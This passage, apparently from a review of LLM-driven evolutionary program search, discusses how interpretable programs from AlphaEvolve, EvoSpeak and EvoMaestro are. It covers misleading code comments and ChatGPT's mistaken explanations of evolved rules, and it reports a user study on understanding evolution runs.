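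The object itself is easier to study because it is a definite set of points or numbers, and mathematicians can look for patterns in it without understanding the program. One such object, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a mathematician who worked on the project.

In generalizer mode, where one program must work for every size of a problem, the program itself is the result. Researchers hope AlphaEvolve will find a pattern in its solutions for small sizes and turn it into a general construction. This is harder, but one of these constructions inspired another paper by Tao. A general construction can also lead to a proof, as happened with the Kakeya sets described earlier.

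Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs may favour simple objects, because many elegant objects have a short description in code and many poor ones don't. Search mode loses some of this advantage, because a program that runs a long search can return an object with no short description.

### Names and comments

Code from a language model usually has sensible variable names and comments, so it looks much clearer than an evolved tree. But a comment can be wrong. Suppose a packing rule chooses the bin with the highest score:

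```
# Prefer the bin that this item will fill most completely
score = space_left - item_size
```

For an item of size 5 and two bins with 10 and 6 units of space left, the scores are 5 and 1. The rule picks the emptier bin, the opposite of what the comment describes. This could easily happen if the comment was right at first and a later edit reversed the sign.

In genetic programming terms, a comment is an intron because it can't affect the program's output. If an edit reverses a sign and improves the score, selection keeps the new code along with the old comment, even if the comment is now false. Unlike a classical intron, a false comment can affect later programs, because the language model reads it before writing the next edit. These errors get harder to find as programs grow, because there are more comments to check.

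One partial check is to remove the comments and see whether a reader, or another language model, still describes the code the same way. A better check is to run the program on a few cases where the comment implies a clear result, such as the two bins above.

### Explanations of evolved rules

EvoSpeak uses ChatGPT a second time at the end of a run, to explain the final rule in plain language. Xu and colleagues present this as a way to increase trust, but they report no test with readers and no measure of the explanations' accuracy. They do print some of the rules ChatGPT studied at the start, with its analysis of them, so anyone can compare the two.

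The analysis contains at least one clear mistake. According to ChatGPT, one rule uses "slack and transport times", but the rule doesn't contain slack (the spare time a job has before it is due) or any other measure of the due date. Another rule twice multiplies a value by the queue length minus itself, which is always zero. ChatGPT describes this rule as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work, without mentioning that part of it does nothing.

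According to Xu and colleagues, the new rules ChatGPT writes also tend to be longer and more complex than GP's random starting rules. EvoSpeak therefore adds explanations without making the rules easier to read. A simple way to test the explanations would be to give people one, describe a new factory situation, and ask which job the rule would choose. The 2020 survey tested formulas in a similar way.

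### Explanations of whole runs

A run of LLM-driven evolution produces dozens or hundreds of programs, so users also need to understand how they differ. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, first watched eight engineers and researchers explore a run of 50 programs in ShinkaEvolve's web interface. The participants consistently reported that the code and scores did not convey the idea behind each program. Two of them found the language model's short descriptions of its edits most helpful, although these were easy to miss in the interface. Another expert, a long-time ShinkaEvolve user, routinely copied code into ChatGPT to ask what it did.

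EvoMaestro displays these descriptions and groups programs by the ideas behind them. Users can ask a language model about the code, suggest an edit, merge two programs, or stop the system from building on a program. In a test, 12 people each used both EvoMaestro and the ShinkaEvolve interface, on different tasks. On average, they rated their understanding of the run at 6.2 out of 7 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with ShinkaEvolve, and they reported a lower workload with EvoMaestro.

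These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the run. A fluent but false explanation could also raise them, and Liang and colleagues warn that the generated explanations may be "plausible yet incorrect". The researchers also did not compare the quality of the final programs. Participants gave their highest rating to the chat feature that explains code, so its accuracy matters a lot.

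In a longer demonstration, one of the paper's co-authors used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days on a problem of routing traffic in a computing cluster. After 92 programs, the co-author noticed that the best one never ran for more than 20 seconds, although the limit was 50. Telling the language model to make the program keep searching until just before the limit raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500, and further work by the co-author and the system brought it to 45,800. There was no comparison run without a person. The useful clue was the running time, which the evaluator had measured, so it didn't depend on a language model's explanation being right.
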